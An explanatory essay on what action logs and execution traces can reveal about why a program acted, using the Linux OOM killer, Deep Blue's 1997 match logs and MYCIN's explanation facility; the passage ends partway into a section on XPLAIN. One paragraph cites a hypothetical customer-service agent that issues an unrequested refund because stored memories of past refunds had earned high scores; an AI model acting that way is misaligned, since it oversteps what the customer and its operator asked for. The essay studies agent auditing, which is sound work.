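# Can an action log explain why a program did what it did?

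## What a log records and what a "why" question asks

Most programs that act on their own keep an action log, a time-ordered record of what they did. A chess program logs its moves, a server logs its commands, and a language-model agent (a language model connected to tools such as a booking system) logs its tool calls. Engineers read these logs to find faults, and auditors read them to check particular decisions. Both often want to know why the program took one action rather than another. Researchers studied this question in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, and they are studying it again now that agents cancel bookings and issue refunds.

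When a Linux computer runs out of memory, its kernel (the core of the operating system) kills a running program to free some. How Tech's *Linux OOM Killer* (2026), an engineering blog article, gives the end of the resulting log line: `Killed process 14392 (postgres) total-vm:8388608kB, anon-rss:4194304kB`. Postgres, a database, had reserved 8 GiB of memory and was using 4 GiB. An engineer who finds this line will want to know why the kernel killed Postgres instead of the Python analytics job running next to it, but the line doesn't explain this or mention the Python job. It also doesn't show which of the two memory figures counted in that choice. According to the Linux kernel's *oom* commit message, developers changed the calculation from the first figure to memory in use plus swap (memory moved to disk), so an old kernel and a new one could print the same line for different reasons.

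Linux can also print a table of the other running programs alongside the line. The example below is for an invented machine with 16 GiB of memory and no swap. The first three columns appear in the log's table, and the fourth shows the kernel's own calculation, which the log omits.

| Program | Memory in use | Administrator's adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres | 4 GiB | 0 | 250 |
| Python job | 1.5 GiB | 0 | 94 |
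| Cache | 8 GiB | −1000 | exempt |

### Log, trace and replay

The kill line and the first three columns are an action log. An execution trace also records the internal steps that led to the program's action. Here it would hold the scores and every check behind them. Those checks are in the kernel's source file *oom kill*. The scoring function discards any program that the kernel may not kill, then reads the administrator's adjustment and discards programs marked as exempt. The rest get a score that reflects their share of memory, and the kernel kills the program with the highest score. According to Arch Linux's manual page *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*, a program using all the memory it is allowed scores 1000, and one using half scores 500.

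Researchers in the field use the term more loosely than this. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a record of an agent's actions, its tool calls and their results, timestamps, and some intermediate states. Such a record contains more than a bare log, but it omits the computation inside the language model.

Many logs do not even record actions fully. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so a reader cannot reconstruct what happened. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, calls for an audit trail that records why the agent acted as well as what it did, including its chain of reasoning. But the log entry in its sample code stores the time, the session, the function name and whether the call was about to start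 or had failed.

Replay means running the program again from recorded inputs and state so that it repeats the same steps. It can make up for a log that lacks detail, since an engineer who has saved the machine's state can rerun the selection and print the scores. But the saved state has to be complete, and it is easy to think it is when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on a benchmark for tool-using agents, with a fixed script in place of the language model. They saved 24 states mid-run and restored several copies of each. The simulated tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. Copies of the same state always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher. The only thing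 missing from the snapshots was the program's position in its stream of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original run. The final grade on the task was the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would not have revealed the problem.

### Three questions in one word

"Why did the kernel kill Postgres?" can be a question about mechanism, meaning what caused the action. The answer is then that Postgres had the highest score, 250, of the programs the kernel was allowed to kill.

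Someone who asks "why" may also want a justification, meaning the reasons the choice was a good one. Here, the justification is that killing Postgres frees 4 GiB, more than any other permitted choice, and so makes another memory failure less likely. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) distinguishes justification from mechanism, because a justification gives the merits of a decision and need not describe how it was reached.

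The questioner may instead want to know what the designers wanted. The Linux kernel developers had general aims that did not concern this database. They wanted a rule that was simple and predictable enough for people to understand its results, and that freed the most memory while respecting the administrator's settings. They also had in mind a particular problem on desktop computers, where the old rule killed the whole graphical desktop instead of the program using too much memory.

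One of these answers can fail while another holds. Suppose the Python job has a fault that makes it use more memory every minute, though it is still small when memory runs short. The account of the mechanism is still correct, but the justification fails because the faulty job will soon fill the space that Postgres leaves. The designers' goal is also unchanged, but their rule has failed to achieve it in this case.

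There may be no justification for what an agent does. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that issues a refund when a customer asks for news of a late parcel. No error appears, and the customer may well be pleased. The cause in this example is a stored memory of past refunds that had earned high scores. That fully explains the mechanism, but it doesn't give a manager a good reason for the refund.

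"Why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller cites from Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because somebody needed them to roll. Aristotle's four kinds of cause include the same pair, as the efficient cause (what brought a thing about) and the final cause (its goal). Both questions have answers for a program, which is perhaps why people switch between them so easily. Its steps follow from one another much as physical events do, and a designer chose them for a purpose.

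### Why this rather than that

Even a question that is plainly about mechanism is usually incomplete. Miller drew on more than 250 publications, and the first finding he lists is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened *rather than* another. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. Speakers often leave the foil unspoken and trust the listener to guess it.

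An answer that assumes the wrong foil, the alternative the asker has in mind, doesn't explain what the asker wanted to know. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but useless if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

People are usually thought to ask questions in this form when something surprises them. They expected one event and got another, and the expected event is the foil. Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Lipton observed that a plain "why did this happen?", taken literally as "rather than not happening", calls for every cause of the event, whereas a contrastive question calls only for what separates two cases. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which formalizes the idea using causal models, likewise requires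 a proper answer to relate the causes of the fact to those of the foil, rather than give two full explanations and leave the reader to compare them.

The invented machine's log supports different answers to a "why" question depending on the foil. The kernel killed Postgres rather than the Python job because Postgres was using more memory, 4 GiB against 1.5. Memory use doesn't explain why it killed Postgres rather than the cache, which was using twice as much as Postgres. The kernel passed over the cache because its setting in the third column was −1000, which, as Linux Magazine's *Facebook releases its own OOM implementation* explains, stops the killer from choosing a program. That setting doesn't explain why the kernel killed Postgres rather than the Python job.

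With a different foil, the question becomes why Linux kills any process instead of refusing a program's request for memory earlier. The log doesn't contain the answer. According to How Tech, Linux grants most requests without setting physical memory aside, and finds the memory only when the program first writes to it.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) builds the same observation into a test for tools that audit agents. In its example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation, and the evidence an auditor needs from the action's history depends on the question. The auditor needs the policy text and the customer's confirmation to find out which policy lay behind the cancellation, but needs the customer's original request to find out where the reservation number came from. The paper's method also compares the action with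 an alternative that lacks the feature in question.

Miller reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree that every "why" question has a foil. They hold that some questions are about the plain fact. People ask these out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and a good answer follows an unbroken chain of causes through time. Some accident investigators probably want that kind of answer. For someone who must explain one decision to a person who expected another, the contrastive reading is the better default, and it is best to identify the foil before opening the log.

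### Two kinds of tree

How easily a reader can find such an answer in a trace depends on how the reasoning in it is structured. Two structures are especially easy to confuse because people casually call both "decision trees".

A decision tree, properly speaking, is a tree of tests in which one case follows a single path from the first test to an answer. Miller has a small table of spiders, beetles, bees and flies that converts into one. Does the animal have eight legs? Then it is a spider. If not, does it have a sting? Then it is a bee. If not, does it have five eyes? Then it is a fly, and otherwise a beetle. An animal with six legs, no sting and five eyes passes through three tests and comes out as a fly. A trace of those three tests is short, and it contains everything that produced the answer. Contrast is easy as well: one finds the test at which the fact and the foil part company. It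 is a fly rather than a beetle because of its eyes, and a fly rather than a spider because of its legs. (Why the tree treats eight legs as the mark of a spider is a further question, and the path has no answer to it.)

A search tree is the tree of possible futures that a program examines before it acts. A chess program starts from the position on the board, tries each of its moves, then each reply to each move, and so on. Where it stops, an evaluation function scores the position, with higher numbers better for the program. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming each side will pick what is best for itself. A toy version with three moves and two replies to each is two plies deep, where a ply is one move by one side.

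| Move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | +2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The opponent will choose the reply that leaves the program worst off, so each move is worth the lower of its two numbers, and the program plays B. Its action log records only that letter. No single path through the tree explains the choice, because it depends on many branches, most of which are never played. The program plays B rather than A because reply 2 to A leads to −1, even though A's other reply leads to the best position in the table. If reply 2 had led to +1, the program would have played A. It plays B rather than C because C's worst case is slightly lower, 0.2 against B's 0.5. These reasons come from different branches, and in a real game such reasons are spread across far more branches than anyone can read.

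### Is a complete record enough?

People disagree about why a log can fail to explain what a program did. One view is that the log must be incomplete. On this view, a program has no private motives behind its steps, so a complete record contains the reasons and only has to be read. Once a reader has the scores for the kernel's decision, or the six numbers in the toy game, there seems to be no further reason to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reflects this outlook when it asks developers of agents to log their reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions.

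There is some evidence that traces can be read well. Vineis and colleagues built a system that turns an agent's trace into a step-by-step report in which every claim must point to an entry in the trace. They compared these reports with ones people had written by hand from the same traces. Under strict marking, the system recovered on average 90%, 84% and 64% of what the human annotators had recorded for the three agents tested, though the samples were small, with 8 to 12 traces per agent. The reports are faithful to the trace, but that doesn't make them faithful to whatever went on inside the model.

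The opposing view is that a record of steps does not contain reasons, however long it is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue this about causes. Before the refund, the agent's history contained a memory of well-rated refunds, the customer's message and the agent's instructions. A reader of the finished transcript can see that all of these were present but cannot tell which of them led to the refund. To find out, one has to return to that moment, remove the memory and let the agent continue. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes a related argument about permission: a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. Miller adds that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is not enough to explain anything, since the listener still has to find the part that matters.

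Much of the dispute is about what a "complete" record includes. If it includes the program's rules, anyone can calculate what the kernel would have done under different conditions. Had Postgres been using 1 GiB, it would have scored about 63, below the Python job's 94, and the kernel would have killed the Python job. Reading the record is enough in this case because the rule fits in a sentence. Nobody can do that calculation by hand for a language model, so a defender of complete records has to rely on replay. Critics can then fairly object that the answer came from a new experiment and not from the record. Purpose is even harder to include. A commit message records the wish to stop Linux from killing people's desktops, but even the most detailed trace of the running kernel would not contain it.

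## Reading a decision from its log: Deep Blue in 1997

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It lost a match to him in 1996 and won a six-game rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. During the rematch, Kasparov suspected that a person had chosen some of the machine's moves, and he asked for its records. IBM released them in 2000, according to Silver (2014). Silver's *Komodo 8*, a series of articles on the chess site ChessBase, compares Deep Blue's moves with those of a later program called Komodo.

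IBM published two versions of the log, one with everything the machine printed and a shorter one with the most readable parts. Both include scores for some of the moves Deep Blue did not play, which an action log would leave out, so they are partial execution traces. They cover only a very small part of the execution, though. The machine printed a few lines per move, but in its longer searches it examined an average of 126 million positions a second, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the builders' own description of it.

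Those lines use chess notation. 26.f4 means that White's 26th move put a pawn on the square f4, and 10...h6, with three dots, is Black's tenth move. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and x marks a capture.

### One line, field by field

In game 2 Deep Blue had White and played 26.f4. John Nunn, a grandmaster whose notes Silver quotes, called it a stunning move for a computer, because strong human players know that opening a second front can break a position already under pressure. This is the last line of search that the machine printed before it moved:

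`11(6) #[Bd1](43)#[f4](46)[TIMEOUT] 46 T=234`

| In the log | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `11` | Depth of this search in plies |
| `(6)` | Silver's guide to the log does not explain it |
| `#` | Probably one move tried |
| `[Bd1](43)` | A move that took the lead, and its score in hundredths of a pawn |
| `[TIMEOUT]` | The time allotted to the move ran out |
| `46` | Score of the leading move when the line ended |
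| `T=234` | Seconds since the search began |

Deep Blue searched the same position repeatedly, going one ply deeper each time and starting with the best move from the previous search. Each search produced a line in the log like this one.

The depth and time fields are easy to take too literally. The depth is nominal, because the machine followed forcing sequences, such as a string of checks, much further than other lines. Campbell and colleagues tested this on Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine, with a position from later in the same game. They estimated that at a nominal depth of 11, the longest lines ran to between 26 and 36 plies. The time apparently includes some of Kasparov's thinking time as well as Deep Blue's, because his previous move appears partway through the depth 9 line of this entry.

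Silver doesn't explain the hash marks, but a finished line contains about as many as White had legal moves (42 here), so each mark probably stands for one move tried. If so, the line above shows a search that stopped after trying two of the 42 moves at depth 11.

The log gives the principal variation, the predicted moves for both sides, underneath each line. This only summarizes the search. Here it begins `pf2f4 Pe5f4p be3f4P`. Small letters are White's pieces, capitals are Black's, and a letter at the end names the captured piece. White's pawn goes from f2 to f4, Black's pawn takes it, and White's bishop takes back. The entry ends with the move played and `14/85:39`, which means that Deep Blue had 85 minutes 39 seconds for the 14 moves it had to make before the next time limit.

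### A move that nearly lost its place

This log entry doesn't support the comment Silver prints above it, that Deep Blue "never even considered anything else". The table omits only the entry's first line, also at depth 8, in which f4 scored 30.

| Depth | Moves that took the lead, in order | Leader at the end | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | f4 (43) | f4 | 2 |
| 9 | f4 (43) | f4 | 33 |
| 10 | f4 (41), Kh2 (42), Bd1 (45) | Bd1 | 119 |
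| 11 | Bd1 (43), f4 (46) | f4, at the timeout | 234 |

At depth 10, the score for f4 fell to 41. Kh2, a quiet king move, overtook it, and then Bd1, a bishop retreat, overtook both. If time had run out then, the machine would have played Bd1. One ply deeper, Bd1 fell to 43 and f4 retook the lead with 46. The next item in the log is the timeout.

Bd1 was a serious candidate. Silver gave the same position to Komodo seventeen years later, and it chose Bd1. Komodo's expected line begins with the same six plies as Deep Blue's at depth 10. The misreading is still understandable, because f4 leads at the start and end of the entry, and a reader who skims it sees little else.

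What the log entry explains depends on which alternative f4 is compared with. Deep Blue played f4 rather than Bd1 because f4 scored 0.03 of a pawn more in the deepest search it had time for. Kh2 scored 0.01 of a pawn more than f4 the last time Deep Blue scored both moves at the same depth. But Bd1 beat Kh2, and Deep Blue apparently ran out of time before it could try Kh2 again at depth 11. The log has no scores for the other 39 legal moves and shows only that none of them took the lead.

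Nunn's remark about a second front is a justification for f4, and probably a good one, but nothing in the log entry corresponds to a second front. Deep Blue chose f4 by comparing two numbers that came out almost equal. Campbell and colleagues say that the search was non-deterministic, because timing affected which of its several hundred processors did which job. Since the margin was so small, a second run from the same position could have ended with Bd1.

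### Whose advantage the score measures

The second misreading concerns which side a positive score favors. Silver explains the log using Deep Blue's tenth move in game 1, 10...h6, which it played as Black. The final score was 4, and he reads this as an advantage of 0.04 for White. Many chess programs print scores from White's side, and Komodo's appear that way in the same article.

Deep Blue's choices show that its scores measured its own advantage rather than White's. In that entry, where it had Black, it switched from h6 (14) to e5 (24) at depth 5, then from e5 (11) back to h6 (19) at depth 9. If the numbers measured White's advantage, it would twice have dropped a move for one it rated as worse for itself. The second part of Silver's *Komodo 8* prints an entry from game 3 that shows the same pattern. Deep Blue again had Black, and before it settled on 16...Kh8 it went from Rad8 (7) to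 Rfb8 (10) to Rfe8 (11) in a single search, then from Rfe8 (5) to a5 (12), then from a5 (4) to Kh8 (9). When it had White, as at 26.f4, it also switched to the move with the higher number every time. The 0.04 was therefore in favour of Black.

Reversing the sign hardly matters for 10...h6, where the score was only 0.04 of a pawn. It matters more for 22...g4, a pawn thrust in the same game. Deep Blue's last score for that move was −24, which means it rated itself about a quarter of a pawn behind. This agrees with Nunn, who took the move for a desperate attempt to disturb White's plans. A reader who reversed the sign would conclude that the machine attacked because it rated its position as better than White's.

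This check can be done without documentation. A program built to pick the highest-scoring move has to switch in the direction that counts as better, so a handful of switches shows which direction that is. The check is worth doing before anyone bases an explanation on a score.

### Two disputed moves

Two strange moves unsettled Kasparov during the match, though accounts often mention only one. They came in different games and have almost nothing in common.

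The earlier one came at the end of game 1, which Deep Blue was losing. In the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Foo interviewed Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers. Campbell said that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then "at the last second" switched to a completely different one. The new move was so bad that the team resigned. Campbell attributed the switch to a bug and called the move random. He doesn't name the move, but the game score in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists 44...Rd1 as Deep Blue's last.

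Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. If that is right, they mistook a bug for deep calculation, which would have been reasonable. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell said that once the program was strong and its builders had debugged it, a strange move was almost always a good move rather than a bug. His theory is that the episode led Kasparov to overrate the machine and so miss a chance to draw game 2. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, speaking for him in Foo's report, denied that the move affected Kasparov's play.

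The other episode came at moves 36 and 37 of game 2, and this time the moves were good. White could have won pawns by moving the queen to b6, and The Independent's chess column reported that grandmasters in the audience expected that move. Nunn's analysis, reproduced in *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), shows that Black gets active play in return for the two pawns. Most programs of the time took the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns with 36.axb5 and then played 37.Be4, which blocked the pawn Black needed to advance.

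Kasparov could not believe that a machine had done this unaided. Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists, report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that after game 3 he suggested people might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He could not reconcile a move like Be4 in game 2 with the end of that game, where the machine had allowed him a draw that he also failed to notice. A week after the match, he wrote admiringly of game 2 and credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger".

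In an often-quoted remark to Wired in 2001, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan called one of Deep Blue's moves "incredibly refined", a way of defending while ahead, and said it sent Kasparov "into a tizzy". Silver applies this to game 2. The remark can't refer to the move caused by the bug in game 1, because Deep Blue was far behind in that game and had no lead to defend.

One explanation of the game 2 moves involves no human helper. Schaeffer and Plaat say that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on Be4, instead of the usual three. Qb6 had ranked first, but in a deeper search it "failed low", meaning that its score was lower than expected, and the best line then changed several times. This fits a rule that Campbell and colleagues describe. When the time for a move was up, Deep Blue normally played its current best move. If that move's score had dropped by 15 hundredths of a pawn or more since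 the previous search, it kept searching for up to about a third of its remaining time. Campbell and colleagues say that Deep Blue used all of this extra time only once in the match, but they don't name the move.

The accounts differ slightly, however, on when Deep Blue rejected Qb6. Schaeffer and Plaat connect the rejection with Be4, which was move 37, while Nunn and The Independent discuss Qb6 as an alternative at move 36. The queen could have gone to b6 on either turn. Deep Blue's log entries for the two moves should show when it dropped Qb6 and by how much the score fell, but Silver's article on the controversy prints neither entry. Anyone who wants to settle the point could start with two sources listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, a 2003 forum post with the log of game 2 and *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), a book by the machine's chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu.

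Silver instead asks what later programs would play. Komodo 8, Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6 all choose 36.axb5. Komodo also rates Qb6 highly if White follows it with Be4, so the choice mattered less than it seemed to in 1997. The three programs' agreement is good evidence that a program can find 36.axb5 without human help, but weaker evidence about Deep Blue because, as some of Silver's readers commented, the later programs benefited from years of better methods.

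### What a score leaves out

Each surviving log entry records which move Deep Blue rated best, at what depth and after how many seconds, and how far that move was ahead of the one it replaced. An explanation that contradicts any of these facts is wrong, which is reason enough to reject ChessBase's comment on 26.f4.

The log does not show why f4 scored 46. Deep Blue's evaluation function was essentially a sum. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, from a particular piece on a particular square to elaborate arrangements around the king, and each pattern raised or lowered the score. The log gives only the total. Campbell and colleagues describe one pattern that they say was critical in game 2. A rook normally gets little credit for standing behind its own pawn, because the pawn blocks it. But if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon be out of the way, the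 evaluation gave the rook about half the value of an open line. White had two rooks behind such a pawn at move 26, and again at move 36, when the pawn made its capture, so the rule probably affected the scores at both points. A reader could not tell from the printed entries that the rule existed, or how many hundredths of a pawn it was worth.

A list of all 8,000 values would not be enough either, because before each search Deep Blue ran a program that reset many of them to suit the position on the board. The same future position could therefore get different scores when the machine was choosing its 26th move and when it was choosing its 27th.

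The entry for Deep Blue's last move in game 2 has a different gap, because it omits a reply that might have drawn the game. Deep Blue played 45.Ra6 with a score of 162, more than a pawn and a half in its favour, and predicted that Kasparov would exchange queens. Kasparov resigned instead. Analysts soon found that he could have moved his queen to e3 and, they believed, drawn by perpetual check. Deep Blue must have searched that move, since it searched every reply to some minimum depth, and must have scored it as harmless. Schaeffer and Plaat say that the draw lay slightly too deep for the machine to find. Silver agrees, and the explanation is plausible, but it comes from later analysis of the position. The log contains only the line that Deep Blue rated best for both sides.

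Bugs are even harder to find from a log. Campbell told Spicer that chess programs are surprisingly robust, and that programmers discover horrendous errors in programs that have been playing reasonable moves all along, because the search makes up for the errors. A faulty term in the evaluation can pull the score the wrong way without producing a move that anyone would question, and the wrong score looks like any other number in the log.

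The Deep Blue team's debugging suggests that the variations the program printed were useful to an expert mainly for showing where to look for a problem. While the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played practice games against Deep Blue, he watched these variations and reported any move that looked wrong, even if it appeared only briefly. Someone then had to find out whether the search or the evaluation was at fault, or whether Benjamin was mistaken and the move was fine. Campbell said that in many cases the team was sure it had found a bug, then learned after a long investigation that every other move was worse. This work took up most of his time, even though he had the source code and the machine as well as the logs.

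### Who kept the log

The analysis so far depends on the log being a true record of what the machine did, which Kasparov's supporters did not accept. IBM had a lot at stake in the match, controlled the logs, and published them three years after Kasparov had asked for them, when it had already retired the machine.

The argument continued in 2015 in the comments under Silver's article. One reader wrote that IBM could easily have inserted the right moves before printing anything. In his view, only a public demonstration with the same machine and settings would have settled the question, and IBM had made that impossible by dismantling Deep Blue. Another reader, who thought cheating unlikely, pointed out that a helper would not have had to invent a move, because a grandmaster at the console could have seen which moves the machine was evaluating and nudged it toward one.

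The second objection is harder to answer because it applies even if every line of the log is genuine. If someone had stopped the search for move 26 at the end of depth 10, Deep Blue would have played Bd1, and the log would correctly have shown Bd1 as its leading move. To detect this, a reader would have to notice that the search had ended early. Readers can partly check this from the timeout marks and running times, but only if they know how much time the machine was supposed to take.

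Benjamin, or someone posting under his name, answered in the same comments. He wrote that the logs show every move Deep Blue played as its principal variation just before it played the move. He said that IBM gave him copies in 1997 and that Kasparov saw them immediately after the match. By his account, IBM was slow to publish them because it didn't think the matter important and "nobody cared other than a bunch of conspiracy theorists". He asked why IBM should have to prove a negative. He also told readers that they would not understand the logs, and one replied that Benjamin could publish the essential parts and explain them.

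His claim about the principal variation can be checked, and it holds for all five entries in Silver's first article. But it supports his case less than it seems to. If it also holds for 44...Rd1, then the log shows a random move as the machine's considered choice, and an entry caused by a bug looks the same as one that records a deliberate decision. The claim also doesn't establish whether the published file is the one the machine produced in May 1997. Benjamin has direct knowledge of that, but he was not a neutral witness, because he had worked for IBM on Deep Blue since 1996.

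It is hard to believe that someone made up these log entries. A forger who wanted to show a machine finding 26.f4 by itself had little reason to make it prefer Bd1 halfway through, and would have been lucky to invent a line for Bd1 that a much stronger program later reproduced for six plies. The entry for 45.Ra6 is embarrassing to IBM because it gives a confident score to a blunder. However, this evidence supports the logs in general, and the accusation was about one or two moves.

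Campbell and colleagues ran the position before 37.Be4 on Deep Blue Jr. for their paper, and published how deep it searched but not which move it chose. The move would have added to the evidence, though it would have come from a smaller machine and the same interested party. A copy of the logs held by someone else would have been stronger evidence. According to a press report, *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, IBM officials agreed on the day before the last game to place one with a neutral party. That copy would preserve the text as it stood before anyone knew who would win the match, and anyone allowed to see it could compare it with the version IBM put on its website. It couldn't prove that nobody had interfered with the machine during game 2, six days earlier.

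## What a record must hold before it can answer "why"

Deep Blue's log gives a total that a reader can't break down into its parts. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s seem to avoid this problem, because each step they took applied a rule that one person had written and another could read. If a complete record of steps is ever enough to explain a decision, it should be enough for these systems.

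The best known of these systems was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors treat severe infections. A doctor typed in facts about a patient, and MYCIN worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs. Under rule 009, a typical example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it is Neisseria. The rule's certainty factor, 0.8 on a scale that runs up to 1, measures how strongly to believe that conclusion if the conditions are definitely true.

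MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It tried the rules that could achieve that goal, and the conditions in those rules became new goals with rules of their own, until it reached a fact that only the doctor could supply. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record MYCIN kept, called the history tree. Each node represents a goal and records which rules MYCIN tried for it, whether each succeeded and, if not, why it failed.

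### Walking up and down the rules

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this part of the project, MYCIN's author Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp. The group then saw that displaying the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a doctor, since MYCIN asked for a fact only when a rule needed it.

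In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN has reached its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types commands instead of answering. Numbers such as 1.3 refer to conditions MYCIN has just printed.

| Command | What MYCIN prints, shortened | Movement in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| `WHY` | To find the organism's category. It is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. Rule 037. | Up to the goal behind the question |
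| `WHY` | To find the organism's identity. Rule 003. | Up to the goal behind that goal |
| `HOW 1.3` | Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. | Down to the rule behind a condition |
| `HOW 1.1` | You said so, in answer to question 11. | Down to an input |

When a doctor typed WHY repeatedly, MYCIN's explanations moved towards the purpose of the whole consultation, while repeated HOWs led back to facts the doctor had supplied. Before each answer, MYCIN printed a fuller version of the question, because its designers knew that WHY alone could mean several things. MYCIN could handle only one of those meanings, roughly "what will you use this for?"

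The history tree also let MYCIN answer questions about things it had not concluded. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. It found one, rule 033, which requires, among other conditions, that the organism be round. MYCIN had already recorded that the organism was a rod, so it never tried the rule. This answer is contrastive, with streptococcus as the foil, and MYCIN could not have produced it from a log of successful rules alone.

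Accounts differ on whom MYCIN's explanations were for. *History*, a draft chapter on expert-system explanations from Simon Brooke's website, argues that MYCIN itself explained nothing, and that a separate module, Randall Davis's TEIRESIAS, produced the explanations as a high-level debugging trace for the engineers who maintained the rules. Scott and colleagues say that explanation was part of the original design, intended to make the program's decisions "acceptable, justifiable, and instructive". The difference matters because the two audiences need different records. Engineers checking whether the right rule fired only need to see which rule it was, but a doctor who has never seen the rule may want to know whether to believe it.

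TEIRESIAS let users type a number after WHY to get a less detailed answer that skipped steps. It used certainty factors to select which steps to skip, treating a step with a certainty of 1 as adding nothing to the explanation. *History* rightly praises this approach, but it first removes the rules their author considered beyond doubt, even if those are the ones the reader would question.

### Which rule fired, and why the rule is sound

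William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about a single rule that he couldn't understand. As Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls, he knew what all the words in it meant but not why it was correct. The rule is short: if the patient is under 8, don't prescribe tetracycline, a common antibiotic. (His 1993 recollection gives the age as 7.)

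He later built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and expected MYCIN's explanations to do much of the work. They did very little of it. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, which appeared in a journal the following year, traces the failure to what the rules leave out. Between the two halves of the tetracycline rule lies a chain of reasoning that MYCIN did not contain:

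1. The drug binds to minerals in a child's growing bones.
2. This permanently blackens the teeth.
3. People don't want black teeth.
4. So the doctor should use another drug.

MYCIN could print the rule and show that the patient was 6, but it could not print any of these steps because nobody had put them in. Adding them would not have improved its conclusions, since the steps are the same for every patient and the program can go straight from the age to the advice.

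The expert who supplied a rule may not know the missing steps either. When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors often couldn't, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they plainly hadn't been using them. So somebody may have to work out the justification for the first time, instead of recovering one that a programmer discarded.

Without the reason for a rule, it is hard to know when to break it. Clancey gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children. The drug stains their teeth but won't kill them, while an infection might. A doctor who knows this can decide to prescribe it anyway, but one who knows only the rule can't weigh the harm against the benefit. Clancey also describes a form of meningitis that surprised doctors when it appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by visiting the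 San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried the organisms to the city. A doctor who understood how the disease spread could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not diagnose them.

The order of MYCIN's questions raises a similar difficulty. Some rules test whether the patient is over 17 before they test for alcoholism, because the author assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to avoid a pointless question. The rules don't state this reason. But MYCIN tried competing rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. A trace shows both kinds of order in the same way, so a student who tried to learn a method of diagnosis from it could mistake an accident of numbering for medical judgment.

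Adding a reason to each rule would help, though a recorded reason can be false. Medical students used to tell themselves that bacteria eat glucose to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial infection. Research has discredited this explanation, but Clancey notes that it still works as a memory aid. It would also satisfy most people who asked why the rule holds.

In 1982 Clancey treated a justification as an objective statement of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of what was wrong with the earlier version of the rule and what the change was meant to fix. He thought people could always find reasons for or against a rule, depending on how they were using it. A design rationale is easier to supply than a proof of correctness, because programmers often know why they changed a rule even if they can't prove that it is right.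 The Linux developers' note about protecting people's desktops is one example.

### Keeping the derivation: XPLAIN

William Swartout tried to recover the missing reasons by recording how a program came to be written. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an ordinary expert system to a recipe. A cook can follow the recipe and make a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The person who devised the recipe did know, and Swartout wanted to preserve that knowledge.

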